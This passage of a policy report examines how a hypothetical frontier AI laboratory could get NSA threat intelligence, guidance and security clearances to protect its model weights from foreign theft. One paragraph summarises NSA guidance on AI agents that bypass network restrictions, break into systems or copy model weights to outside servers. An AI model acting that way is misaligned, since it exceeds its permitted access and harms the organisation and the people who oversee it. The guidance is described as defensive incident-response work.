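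The centre concentrates on those providers because they can spread a warning to all their customers. According to MeriTalk, Adamski put the defence industrial base at more than 300,000 companies and told an industry audience that the centre could not talk to them all. The NSA's published minimum is a third of that figure, and even on that count 1,300 partners would be little more than 1 per cent.

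The NSA reported that its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center took part in around 35,000 analytical exchanges across more than 800 channels in fiscal 2024. That averages about 44 exchanges per channel a year, or less than one a week, although some channels must be far busier than others.

Blocked connections are harder to interpret because an infected computer can request the same blocked domain repeatedly. Among more than 20 suppliers to US European Command, the centre's programme blocked over 3.4 million threats, 3.2 million of them (about 94 per cent) with NSA indicators. That share suggests that the NSA's lists added a lot to the commercial ones. But a computer that tried a blocked domain once a minute would generate 525,600 blocks in a year, so seven such computers could account for all 3.4 million.

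The penetration tests come closer to measuring whether security improved. In a small pilot, companies found more than 25,000 internal vulnerabilities and fixed thousands of the serious ones. The service can confirm each repair, but it isn't known how many of those flaws an attacker would have used.

The best evidence of prevented attacks comes from individual cases. While helping more than 50 transport companies that work for the military, the NSA found contractors running software with known flaws, and hackers trying to exploit those flaws. It alerted the companies, which patched their systems within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in. This is the result such alerts should produce, but the NSA chose the example and did not name the companies. Without a comparison group, the companies might also have patched in time without the alert.

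An inspector general or congressional committee could test the service better than a company can. It could draw 100 warnings at random from the centre's records and ask the following about each:

- How much time passed between collection and delivery?
- Did the company already have the information from a commercial source?
- Did the company change anything as a result?
- Had the attacker already got in?

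The laboratory could keep the same record for the warnings it receives. If commercial feeds had already listed most of the indicators, the NSA would be adding little. If the laboratory's logs often showed traffic to a domain before the NSA warned about it, the intelligence would be coming too late.

Overseers could also examine the centre's capacity. The NSA's fiscal 2024 review gives no staff number or budget for the centre. Otto reported that former director Paul Nakasone warned in October 2026 of growing retirement pressure on the agency's workforce. A former official told Infobae that the agency was begging people, especially leaders, to come back. Matishak reported that Rudd had given the agency 30 days from early September to reorganise, and that officials expected the speed to "break things". On 20 October the NSA was still directing defence contractors to the centre's services under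 the old name.

### The AI Security Center and its guidance

The NSA launched the AI Security Center in September 2023 as a branch of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. On its website, the NSA now calls the office the Super Intelligence Security Center and still lists it under the Collaboration Center. The NSA says the office is meant to promote the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base.

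The office works against foreign threats to AI systems that the government would want to use in national security systems, builds partnerships with the companies and agencies that would supply or use such AI, and publishes advice on AI security. It also uses foreign intelligence to understand threats to intellectual property, which would include the theft of model weights. Its original remit therefore covers a frontier AI company mainly as a supplier to the government, although President Trump's June 2026 memorandum also named the office for partnerships to protect advanced AI more broadly.

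The office's publications are open to anyone. The main NSA guidance on AI so far includes:

- **November 2023:** *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and others, for developers as well as users of AI.
- **April 2024:** *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the office's own first release, for organisations that run models built by someone else.
- **May 2025:** *AI Data Security*, on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems.
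- **December 2025:** advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.
- **October 2026:** *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, with NIST, CISA and others.

The NSA (2024) addressed the April 2024 guidance to defence companies and owners of national security systems. According to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*, the NSA advised organisations to restrict access to the model weights, log the model's inputs and outputs, watch for repetitive queries that could be attempts to extract information, and hire outside experts to test the system before using it. It also advised them to keep checking the machines of anyone with privileged access for signs of an intruder.

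The NSA (2025) turned to data with the May 2025 guidance, which matters to the laboratory because of the risk of poisoned training examples.

The October 2026 guidance covers AI agents that take significant actions their users did not intend. Examples include agents that bypass network restrictions, break into systems or move sensitive data where it shouldn't go (NSA, 2026). The guidance gives ten practices for preparing for such incidents, detecting and containing them, and recovering afterwards. An agent that copied an AI company's model weights to an outside server would cause much the same loss as a human thief.

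### Testing the guidance against a state thief

The April 2024 measures would make the laboratory's weights much harder to steal, even for a foreign intelligence service that made them a top priority. A stolen password would be less likely to open the weight storage, the logs might reveal an unusual transfer, and checks on administrators' machines might find an intruder who had been waiting for months.

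The guidance was meant to cover only part of the laboratory's problem, however. It assumes that a finished model arrives from another organisation, while the laboratory also has to protect its training clusters, its researchers and the master copies of its models. The 2023 guidelines for developers fit the laboratory's situation better.

The guidance also doesn't specify how strong the measures should be, and tells organisations to adapt them to their own circumstances. The measures align with a minimum set of protections that CISA and NIST recommend to all organisations, based on the most common and damaging threats. The NSA says the advice is especially relevant in high-threat settings, but an engineer trying to stop a state operation needs more exact targets, such as a limit on how much data may leave the network holding the weights.

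A recruited engineer would be harder to guard against, because he could have permission to do much of what the theft requires. The guidance recommends software that looks for unusual user behaviour, which might catch him copying a large file. But the guidance can't give the laboratory the government records or knowledge of state techniques that its own vetting and testing lack.

None of the publications listed above focuses on protecting a developer's weights from a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 Tahira Mammen, then the AI Security Center's acting chief, told Federal News Network that protecting model weights was one subject where the NSA could add its own expertise. She called the April guidance a first checklist for bringing in outside AI and said more specific publications would follow. The laboratory could ask the office whether it has unpublished advice on weights and whether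 it could release any of it.

### A frontier AI company without a defence contract

A frontier AI company that has neither a contract with the Department of War nor access to its non-public information does not qualify for the centre's free services. The stated rule makes no exception for companies whose models are important to national security.

A single small subcontract would meet the rule, so many AI companies could qualify. In 2026 Security Magazine cited reports that the government was making Anthropic's Mythos model available to agencies including the NSA. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so a company that supplies it with a model may well have a qualifying contract, depending on who signed the contract and its terms.

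Even if the laboratory qualified, the services might not cover all its networks, because the department funds the services largely to protect its own information. If the laboratory had one defence contract, it should ask in writing whether the centre would also help protect research networks that hold model weights but no defence information.

The centre can also work beyond individual contracts when the department has a strong interest in an industry. In fiscal 2024 it began campaigns to give analytical support to semiconductor manufacturers. An AI company could cite these campaigns when asking for similar support, although they followed the department's priorities for weapon supply chains.

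Without a contract, the laboratory can still use a good deal:

- **Public warnings.** In October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI in an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government who were targeting sensitive data (NSA (2026)). The laboratory can search its systems for the activity described in such advisories as soon as they appear.
- **Commercial versions of the services.** Many companies sell DNS filtering, internet scanning and penetration testing. The NSA also publishes advice on choosing a protective DNS provider.
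- **Providers that work with the centre.** The laboratory's cloud or security company may already be using NSA intelligence to protect its customers. The non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from giving details, but the laboratory can ask whether it is a partner and how quickly it acts on government warnings.
- **Software updates.** Flaws that the NSA reports to manufacturers get fixed for every customer, provided that the customer installs the fix.

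These sources would give the laboratory general protection, often after larger partners had already received the information. They wouldn't give it an analyst to call about a suspicious connection, or a warning that a foreign service had chosen it as a target. If the NSA learned of such a plan, it could still tell the laboratory or ask the FBI to do so, but the laboratory would have no established way to receive the warning. It should at least give both agencies the name and number of a security officer they can reach at night.

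## The Enduring Security Framework and its briefings for cleared executives

The Enduring Security Framework (ESF) is a working group in which US officials and companies from the information technology, communications and defence industries work on threats to national security systems and critical infrastructure. The NSA acts as its secretariat. Analysts at the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center talk to companies on unclassified systems. The ESF, by contrast, started with classified briefings, for which officials brought chief executives to Washington two or three times a year. A briefing in 2010 led computer makers to change how their machines protect the software that starts them.

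The framework's current activity is much less clear. The NSA lists no publication from it after July 2024, and the legal arrangement that let its members meet in private ended in March 2025. An AI company should find out whether the group is still active before trying to join.

### From chief executives to technical panels

The framework grew out of informal meetings that Gordon England, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, held with industry, and out of concerns in the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies. According to an anniversary booklet on the website of CISA, the government told the NSA in October 2008 to set the group up with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its top tier first met in January 2009. It has three tiers:

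- The Executive Steering Group sets the direction. Its leaders are the Deputy Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and the chief executives of participating companies.
- The Operations Group picks issues that can have a definite result. It includes the directors of the NSA and CISA and chief technology officers from industry.
- Working panels of technical specialists from government and industry each study one topic and recommend fixes.

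A classified concern would become a published fix roughly as follows:

1. Officials describe the threat to the chief executives in a closed session.
2. The steering group decides that the threat needs joint work and gives the Operations Group an objective.
3. The Operations Group defines the result it wants and oversees a panel.
4. The panel writes requirements or recommendations that leave out how the government learned of the threat.
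5. Member companies apply them to their own products and networks, and the group may publish a version for everyone else.

The framework cannot order a company to do anything, so the process depends on executives who have heard the briefing and have the power to change a product. The booklet gives dates for eight panels:

| Topic | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping US high-performance computing competitive | October 2008 to December 2009 | 14 |
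| Computer firmware | September 2010 to June 2011 | 9 |
| Employees' own mobile devices on company networks | June 2011 to April 2013 | 22 |
| Network attacks and destructive malware | February to October 2012 | 8 |
| Recovering from destructive malware | August 2013 to September 2016 | 37 |
| Risks of outsourced network services | December 2015 to December 2018 | 36 |
| Risky software and service suppliers | March 2017 to December 2019 | 33 |
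| Reliable time signals | September 2017 to December 2019 | 27 |

The first four panels lasted about 13 months on average, and the last four lasted about 33 months. The later topics were broader, which may explain the difference. A company with an urgent problem should still ask how long a panel is likely to take.

### The 2010 firmware briefing

When a computer starts up, it first runs its firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware and loads the operating system. On a personal computer this is the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System). It is stored on a rewritable memory chip so that manufacturers can update it. If malicious software can also rewrite the chip, an attacker can replace the BIOS with junk data, and the computer will no longer start.

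In spring 2010 officials described this danger to the heads of technology companies at a secret session. "We can turn your computer into a brick," they said, according to a participant quoted in an NPR story that GBH (2012) carried. The story named Dell and Hewlett-Packard among the companies whose chiefs attended such briefings. The hosts were the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command. Each executive received a one-day top-secret clearance.

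The briefings covered some of the cyberweapons that the NSA and Cyber Command had developed for use against adversaries. This was unusual, because attack techniques are among the things the agency is least willing to share. Alexander hinted at the reason for the disclosure in Senate testimony in 2012, when he said that if his own people could do such things, other countries' experts could too.

The manufacturers already knew about the firmware's design weakness, but had not realised that an adversary could get into a machine and use the weakness to destroy it. After the briefing they ordered changes to their computers, and GBH reported that no damage had been done.

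The briefing therefore gave the executives a reason to fix a flaw their companies had already found. A one-day clearance was workable because the engineers understood the design, so an executive could order a change without telling them what he had heard. If the repair had depended on details of the attack, the engineers would have needed those details too, and probably clearances to receive them.

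Public accounts disagree about how immediate the danger was. GBH's sources said the warning came from research into a design flaw that an adversary could "conceivably" exploit. In December 2013 Alexander and Debora Plunkett, the NSA's head of information assurance, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that a foreign country had developed BIOS malware disguised as a software update. The Register's *NSA alleges 'BIOS plot to destroy PCs'* (2013) noted that they named neither the country nor the computer maker that had asked for help. The officials were on the programme to defend the agency after Edward Snowden's disclosures about its surveillance, so they had a reason to describe a success. In the booklet, Anne Neuberger, the framework's first chief, wrote of an "imminent threat" and of millions of protected machines.

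Both accounts could be true if the research followed the discovery of a real plot. There is better evidence that manufacturers changed their designs than that they stopped an attack, and no public count supports the figure of millions.

### The link to NIST's guidance

The firmware panel began work in September 2010, some months after the briefing. By June 2011 it had written requirements for protecting the BIOS on personal computers and servers, and had covered network devices and the firmware on add-in cards. It also designed ways for a machine to report whether its firmware was intact.

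NIST published its own guidance while the panel was still at work. Cooper, Polk and colleagues (2011), in *BIOS Protection Guidelines*, usually cited as SP 800-147, described the same danger in unclassified terms. They warned that corrupting the BIOS could disable a computer permanently, and that malware hidden there could persist. They recommended these protections for desktop and laptop computers:

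- The computer accepts an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, which an attacker can't forge without the signing key.
- Nothing can alter the BIOS outside that update process.
- No other component, including the main processor, can bypass the check.
- As an option, someone physically present at the machine can authorise an update.

Together these measures would stop a malicious program from making a computer useless by sending it a false update, but they wouldn't stop someone who replaced the chip or tampered with the machine before delivery.

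There is little evidence that the secret work led to the public document, though their dates and subject suggest it might have. Cooper and colleagues thanked NIST reviewers and people who commented on a public draft, and mentioned neither the NSA nor the framework. Member companies could have sent comments, but nothing published shows that they did. Andrew Regenscheid, a co-author, gave a different reason for the project in Route Fifty's *Your PC's trusty BIOS could make an attractive cyber target* (2011), saying that manufacturers were moving to a new type of firmware, UEFI, and NIST saw a chance to influence it.

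NIST's next projects also overlapped with the panel's. It issued guidance on detecting altered firmware in late 2011 and a draft of *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* in 2012. That makes some exchange of ideas more likely. However, the framework's booklet credits the framework with giving NIST guidance on software development in 2022 and makes no similar claim about firmware. The two efforts may have run in parallel, each responding to a problem that specialists already knew about. Business Recorder reported that technical professionals and officials had worried about start-up code before Snowden's documents appeared, and that Alexander had privately urged technology chiefs to act on it.

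### Why firmware suited a secret briefing

The officials had one specific flaw to describe. A few companies made most of the world's personal computers, so a single meeting could reach people who controlled much of the market. Those companies could fix the flaw in their next designs without waiting for millions of customers to change their habits. Their engineers could implement and test the instruction "reject unsigned updates" without knowing which country had prompted it.

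The timing also helped, because manufacturers were already replacing the old kind of BIOS and could add protections to the new design. It is hard to say how long the repair would have taken without the briefing.

The hypothetical laboratory could look for its own problems that fit this pattern. Firmware on AI accelerators is a good candidate, because only a few companies design these chips, they control the code, and requiring signed updates reveals no intelligence. The 2011 NIST guidance would not have covered this firmware, since it left out firmware stored on add-in cards, such as video cards. If the NSA knew of a way to plant code in an accelerator, the laboratory should want the chip designer's chief executive at the same briefing, because the laboratory can refuse to buy a weak chip but can't redesign it.

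Theft by a recruited engineer doesn't fit this approach, because many companies would have to change how they hire, supervise and limit access, and a frightening briefing would give them little to build. A panel worked on detecting insider attacks through network data, which the booklet dates to March 2016. The laboratory could ask whether the panel's recommendations are available.

A secret briefing can also make a threat sound worse than it is. "We scare the bejeezus out of them," a government participant told NPR. Alarm can be useful. Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer of the security company Mandiant, knew of a chief executive who had never understood the threat until Alexander explained it to him. But an executive with a one-day clearance can't take the evidence away to check it. Before leaving the room, he should ask which change would stop the attack and how much of the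 explanation he may share with whoever has to make that change. An overseer can later compare the date of the briefing with the date the product or setting changed.

### The later public papers

For its first 12 years the framework put its name to nothing public. The first exception was a paper on threats to 5G mobile networks in May 2021. NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* lists ten more releases between September 2022 and July 2024:

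- Three on 5G and related radio networks.
- Four on the software supply chain, including open-source code and software bills of materials, which are lists of the components in a program.
- Two on managing identities and logins.
- One on taking part in the bodies that write technical standards.

These papers can reach many more people than a briefing. The framework's booklet describes many of the 5G papers as the first of their type from the US government. But most of the releases recommend practices, such as how a customer should use a list of software components, and a specialist without a clearance could write much of that. According to NSA's *News & Highlights*, the 2024 paper argued that the United States should take part in and lead global standard-setting. The case for this would be much the same without intelligence.

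A closed forum could still have helped in ways the finished papers wouldn't reveal. Intelligence may have determined which topics they covered, or led officials to remove advice that an adversary could already defeat. Competing companies may also talk more openly about their weaknesses when outsiders aren't listening. That requires privacy but not clearances, so an AI company could get the same benefit without classified discussions. An overseer with access to the drafts could ask the NSA which recommendations would have been different without classified information. If none would have been, a public working group could probably have done the same work with more contributors.

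### A small membership and the Google emails

The framework has always been small. It appears to have grown from 13 companies in 2010 to 34 in 2023, based on the booklet's chart of industry participation. The chart's text lists the company counts (13, 17, 18, 28 and 34) separately from the years (2010, 2014, 2018, 2021 and 2023), so matching them in order is an inference. It fits the booklet's statement that participation almost tripled, and it would put the jump from 18 to 28 companies in 2021, when communications companies joined.

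Even 34 members is a small fraction of the Collaboration Center's 1,300 partners. The agency can tell a few companies things it would never tell a thousand, but the rest have to wait for a product change or a published paper. Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, called this a "policy dilemma" in 2012 and wanted to know how the government could share threat information with companies at the unclassified level and in real time.

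Membership can also weaken customers' trust in a company. In 2014 Al Jazeera published emails between Alexander and the Google executives Eric Schmidt and Sergey Brin. In one, from June 2012, Alexander asked Schmidt to spend four hours at a secure site near San Jose for a classified discussion of threats. ITPro's *Leaked emails show NSA's close ties with Google* reported that the emails suggested a closer relationship than Google had implied. EPIC's *New Documents Reveal Close Ties Between NSA and Tech Companies* (2014) explained that the emails were released under the Freedom of Information Act, not leaked. EPIC, a privacy group, had earlier sued the NSA for records of its work with Google after the 2010 hack of the company from China.

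The emails appeared within a year of Snowden's disclosures, when many readers were ready to believe that Google had given the NSA its users' data, though a meeting about security threats is not evidence that it had. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told VentureBeat that large telecom and internet companies had an "extremely intimate relationship" with the NSA and little obligation to tell the whole truth about such matters.

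The damage was worse because Google had not described the briefings before others did. The hypothetical laboratory has foreign staff, investors and perhaps customers who would react badly to a surprise. Before its first meeting, it should publish a short, truthful statement of what it discusses with the agency and what it never hands over, such as customers' conversations. It should also assume that its emails to officials may become public even if the meetings stay closed.

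### The law that allowed closed meetings

The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires a charter, public meetings and published records when the government gathers a group of outsiders to advise it. Companies would not discuss unfixed flaws in public, so in March 2006 DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), under which groups of companies and agencies could claim an exemption from those rules. The Federal Register's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006) listed the council's purposes as planning, coordination and carrying out security programmes. The framework belonged largely to the defence and intelligence agencies, but it used this DHS authority.

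The government renewed CIPAC's charter in late 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Less than four months later, on 13 March 2025, DHS terminated it under an executive order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. The same decision ended the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the partnerships survived but lost their protection for confidential discussions. Industry's own councils could still meet, but with less assurance that what they told officials would stay confidential.

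Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* reported that CISA told members on a call the next day that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name". That took more than 15 months, until DHS introduced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) welcomed it as the end of a long period without a formal framework.

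The Secretary of Homeland Security exempted the new council, ANCHOR-CI, from the advisory committee law, and officials from intelligence agencies may take part, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. CISA manages four types of council, organised by infrastructure sector, by industry, by region and across sectors. The public can't attend meetings, but CISA has to post an agenda for each one. ANCHOR-CI lasts for two years unless the Secretary extends it, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*.

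The government also has more control over who takes part than it did under CIPAC, when industry largely organised its own councils. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that CISA must now approve the councils, their leaders and their members, which could slow them down or make discussion less candid. The notice that set up the body left out many of the rules on membership, ethics and records that CIPAC's charter had contained. But Murray points out that cloud providers, data-centre operators and advanced technology companies never fitted well into the old sectors, and the new industry councils could give them a place. That would suit a frontier AI company better than trying to qualify as a defence contractor.

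A separate 2015 law gives companies some legal protection when they share threat information with the government one to one. Congress extended it only through fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, so the laboratory's lawyers should check whether it is still in force before relying on it.

### Whether the framework still meets, and whether AI developers belong

Public evidence doesn't settle whether the framework still meets. In November 2025, eight months after CIPAC ended, the NSA's overview page still described the framework as operating under it. CISA's *Enduring Security Framework (ESF)* also cites the abolished authority. Agencies often leave old web pages in place, so these descriptions suggest neglect more than continued activity. In September 2026, the framework's newest listed release was still the July 2024 paper on standards. That gap is weak evidence that the group has stopped,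 because it worked for 12 years before it published anything under its own name.

CyberScoop, AFCEA and HSToday don't mention the framework in their reports on ANCHOR-CI. CISA would have to approve the framework, or a similar group, as a council before it could use the new exemption. The framework may have quietly moved to ANCHOR-CI, its companies may now meet officials one at a time, or it may have lapsed. The best outside check is CISA's posted agendas, which should list a cross-sector group with NSA participation if one is meeting under ANCHOR-CI.

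The membership is equally hard to establish, because neither the NSA nor CISA publishes a list of companies. According to EPIC, the chiefs of Google and Microsoft, which both build AI models, received invitations in the early years, though an invitation doesn't prove current membership. There is no public evidence that a company founded to build AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has ever belonged. The framework drew its members from three industries, including information technology, which could reasonably cover AI developers. The NSA did not credit the framework when it announced its October 2026 guidance on AI incidents.

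The hypothetical laboratory should therefore put three questions to the NSA in writing:

- Has the Executive Steering Group met since March 2025?
- Under what legal authority do companies now meet officials as a group?
- Can an AI developer join, and who decides?

If the framework has lapsed, the laboratory can still ask for what worked in 2010, a single classified briefing on one flaw for the few chief executives whose companies could fix it. Officials would have to grant short-term clearances again, and the session would need a legal basis if the companies were to advise the government as a group.

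## Getting a company's people and premises cleared

The one-day clearances of 2010 covered a single briefing. For lasting access to government secrets, a company has to join the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush set up in January 1993 through Executive Order 12829. The program has a single set of rules for companies, Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, better known as the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020). For defence work, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies the rules and investigates both companies and their staff.

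A company needs a sponsor, a review of its foreign ownership, clearances for its key managers and then for other staff, and finally an approved room and network. Some of these steps can overlap. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, and a cleared engineer may then be unable to use what she has learned, because changing the company's code would reveal it.

### Finding a sponsor

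A company can't apply for its own clearance. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires it to have a sponsor, which must be a government agency that awards contracts or a contractor that already has a clearance. The company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign government. It isn't clear that wanting better security would count, even if a theft would do great damage.

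The government shares secrets with contractors because it needs work from them, and every person who knows a secret could leak it. If companies could sponsor themselves for a clearance, many would probably want one as a credential. The rule already forbids them to use a clearance in advertising.

A sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage, and the rule covers agreements as well as contracts. The hypothetical laboratory could therefore ask the NSA to sponsor it under one of the security partnerships that President Trump called for in June 2026. The White House memorandum doesn't mention clearances, so officials would have to decide whether such a partnership needs classified access. A contract to run a model on a classified network clearly needs that access, but under the need-to-know rule it wouldn't let the laboratory's staff hear about attacks on the laboratory's commercial servers.

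A limited clearance might be enough for a single exchange about one hardware flaw. It covers one narrowly defined contract or circumstance. The sponsoring agency has to explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the clearance ends when that need ends.

### Foreign investors

DCSA next asks whether a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work. The company answers a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, about foreign shareholdings of 5 per cent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts and foreign income.

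Foreign ownership doesn't automatically disqualify a company. The remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

| The foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares but can't appoint a director | Board resolution | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified matters |
| Can appoint a director but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement | The investor keeps its seat, and cleared US directors oversee security |
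| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a voice, but the most sensitive information may require an extra government finding |
| Controls the company and agrees to give up its vote | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the shares |

The extra finding is called a national interest determination. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the programme, says officials make it at the same time as the decision on the company's clearance. It takes longer only when another agency controls the information and must agree, which is the case for nuclear weapons data, communications security material and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). A company asking the NSA for help would probably want information from the last two categories. The 2020 manual removed the requirement for some companies with owners in close allied countries.

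If a foreign fund owned 8 per cent of the hypothetical laboratory and could appoint one director, a security control agreement would probably be enough. But frontier AI companies raise money often, and a new investor can change that, so the laboratory should talk to DCSA before it signs the next funding round.

### Key managers

Three people must hold clearances before the company can have one: the senior manager responsible for its operations, the facility security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat programme. The last two must be employees and US citizens. DCSA may require others to be cleared too. Managers who don't need access to classified information can go without a clearance if the board formally excludes them from it.

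When a board excludes some executives from access to classified information, those who approve spending may not know what it is for. For example, if the chief executive is the senior manager but the finance director has been excluded, the chief executive may have to ask him to fund a shielded room without telling him why it is needed.

A company with a foreign chief executive or complicated ownership may prefer to put its classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA processes the parent and the subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. A subsidiary makes government contracts easier, but it is a poor way to bring in defensive knowledge because the engineers who guard the model weights would still work for the parent.

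### Clearing staff, and how long it takes

Normally, only US citizens can get a clearance. A non-citizen with a rare skill that a contract urgently needs can sometimes get a limited access authorisation, but it goes no higher than Secret and doesn't cover intelligence information.

Applicants fill in the government's background questionnaire. DCSA investigates them, and officials then weigh the results in a step called adjudication. ClearanceJobs reported the latest average times that DCSA has given industry, at a meeting that also covered the third quarter of fiscal 2026:

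| Level | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

If the laboratory found a sponsor and filed Top Secret clearance applications on 1 December 2026, an application that took the average time would finish on 1 August 2027. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) would require a further decision.

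These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because DCSA now reports the average for all cases, while the earlier figures covered only the fastest 90 per cent. In March, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret on the old measure. *Time-to-Billing on a Cleared Hire*, a blog post on a job site for cleared workers, gives 243 days for Top Secret in April 2025, also on the old measure. Including the slowest tenth of cases can only raise the average, so a current average of 243 days for all cases suggests that Top Secret clearances have become somewhat faster since April 2025.

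DCSA's backlog has also shrunk, to about 117,000 cases at the end of 2025, 56 per cent fewer than in January 2025, according to the government's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. But demand for new investigations has risen since February 2026.

An official who quotes a much shorter time may mean the investigation alone. *What DCSA Actually Does*, from the same job site, puts that stage at 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret in the second quarter of fiscal 2026. It also gives the official end-to-end goals of 40 days for moderate-risk positions and 75 for high-risk ones, but the averages in late fiscal 2025 were 109 and 220 days.

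Temporary eligibility, usually called an interim clearance, can come much sooner, and in 2022 it took about a week on average. Holders have limited access to the most sensitive kinds of information, and the government can withdraw the clearance while the investigation continues.

Cleared staff must report foreign travel and foreign contacts, and the government checks their records continuously. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in these checks. An unresolved alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme even while she continues in her old one. Companies complained to DCSA that they can't tell how long it will take to resolve an alert.

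### An approved room and network

A cleared company needs separate approval from DCSA to store classified material on its premises. Until it has that approval, its cleared staff have to read classified documents at a government office or another approved site. Under eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, the company is responsible for any classified material it holds.

A company may need little more than an approved safe and the right procedures to store paper documents marked Secret. SCI needs a secure facility that the government has accredited. The draft SL5 standard allows a laboratory's own security chief to certify a room, but that wouldn't qualify the room for SCI.

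Any computer that processes classified information also needs government authorisation and must stay off the company's ordinary network. The laboratory could copy some of its code onto such a computer so that cleared engineers could examine it alongside a classified report. Copying a corrected file back would be harder, because someone would have to check that it contained no classified information.

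### Faster exceptions

**Critical infrastructure.** President Obama's Executive Order 13691, signed in 2015, let the Department of Homeland Security clear companies without an ordinary classified contract if they take part in a designated programme for protecting critical infrastructure. This is the closest existing match to the laboratory's problem, since the purpose is to help owners defend their own systems. The government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, and an AI company could argue that its data centres belong in it. But Homeland Security chooses the participants, and the company would also have to persuade the NSA to share anything.

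**One-time access.** Executive Order 12968 allows a cleared person to see specific information above her usual level for up to 180 days, if the need is urgent and unlikely to recur. Officials must keep a written record of what she sees. An agency can also give someone without a clearance access to classified information for a single meeting, as one did with the computer makers' executives.

**Emergencies.** Under section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526, the head of an agency, or someone the head designates, may disclose classified information to a person who isn't otherwise eligible when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The information stays classified, and the agency must disclose as little as possible, to as few people as possible, and report the disclosure to whoever classified the information.

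An ongoing theft of model weights might count as a matter of defending the homeland, particularly if the model could help someone build a weapon, but a general worry about future attacks almost certainly wouldn't. The order doesn't define the boundary, so the laboratory should ask the NSA before an emergency arises.

### What the government can classify, and what a cleared person can do with it

Executive Order 13526 lets an official classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and if its release could damage national security. The information must also belong to one of the order's categories. The most relevant here are intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the weaknesses or capabilities of systems related to national security.

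Most threat intelligence and attack techniques fit these categories easily. So does a flaw that NSA researchers found in a commercial chip, even though anyone can buy the chip. It is much harder to justify classifying a general design for isolating a network, which is one reason so much of the engineering needed for SL5 is public.

To see classified information, a cleared person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for her work. She may discuss it only with people who meet the same conditions, in approved places and on approved systems. She can't send it to a colleague over the company's chat service or paste it into an AI assistant that runs on an ordinary server. People with SCI access must submit some of their later writing for government review, which could affect researchers who publish papers.

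She can still ask the agency for a version she may use at her desk, and she can challenge the classification if she thinks it is wrong. Under the order's implementing rules, the agency should normally give a first written answer within 60 days.

### A fix can reveal the secret

Suppose an engineer reads in a Top Secret report that a foreign service can take over a server by sending the accelerator's driver a particular command with an oversized length field. She could prevent the attack with one line of code that rejects the command whenever the field is too large.

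Hundreds of colleagues and automated tools can read the code repository where she would put the check. Anyone who wondered why she had added it could work backwards to the flaw, as security researchers often do by comparing software before and after an update. If the foreign service had a source in the company, it would learn that the United States knew its method, and might look for the leak. If the NSA was using the same flaw for spying, it could lose that access too.

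The engineer may also be breaking the rules. Classified information stays classified when someone puts it in a new form. Whether a line of code reveals classified information depends on guidance from the agency that wrote the report, so she has to ask before she changes anything.

There are a few ways around the problem, each with a cost:

- The agency approves the exact change in advance, together with an innocent explanation that is also true. This takes officials' time for every fix.
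- The company makes a much broader change. It might block every driver command that its model servers don't use, which is good practice anyway and doesn't point to any one of them. This takes more work and may break something.
- The chip maker fixes the flaw for all its customers, as the computer makers did with their firmware. The agency must then be willing to lose the flaw for its own operations.
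- The company makes the fix only on its classified system. This keeps the secret, but leaves the master copy of the weights as exposed as before.

The broader change is probably the best choice for an AI company, since it often needs no further permission. The company should still ask, because an unusual burst of security work soon after a briefing can also reveal something about the briefing.

### Sixty engineers and three findings

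Suppose that the laboratory has found a sponsor and passed its ownership review. Apart from the 60 storage engineers it starts with, the numbers here are assumptions:

| Stage | Engineers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Run the weight storage | 60 | The starting point |
| Could normally be eligible | 30 | Half are US citizens |
| Agree to apply | 24 | One in five would rather not |
| Have a sponsored position | 10 | The government agrees that ten need access |
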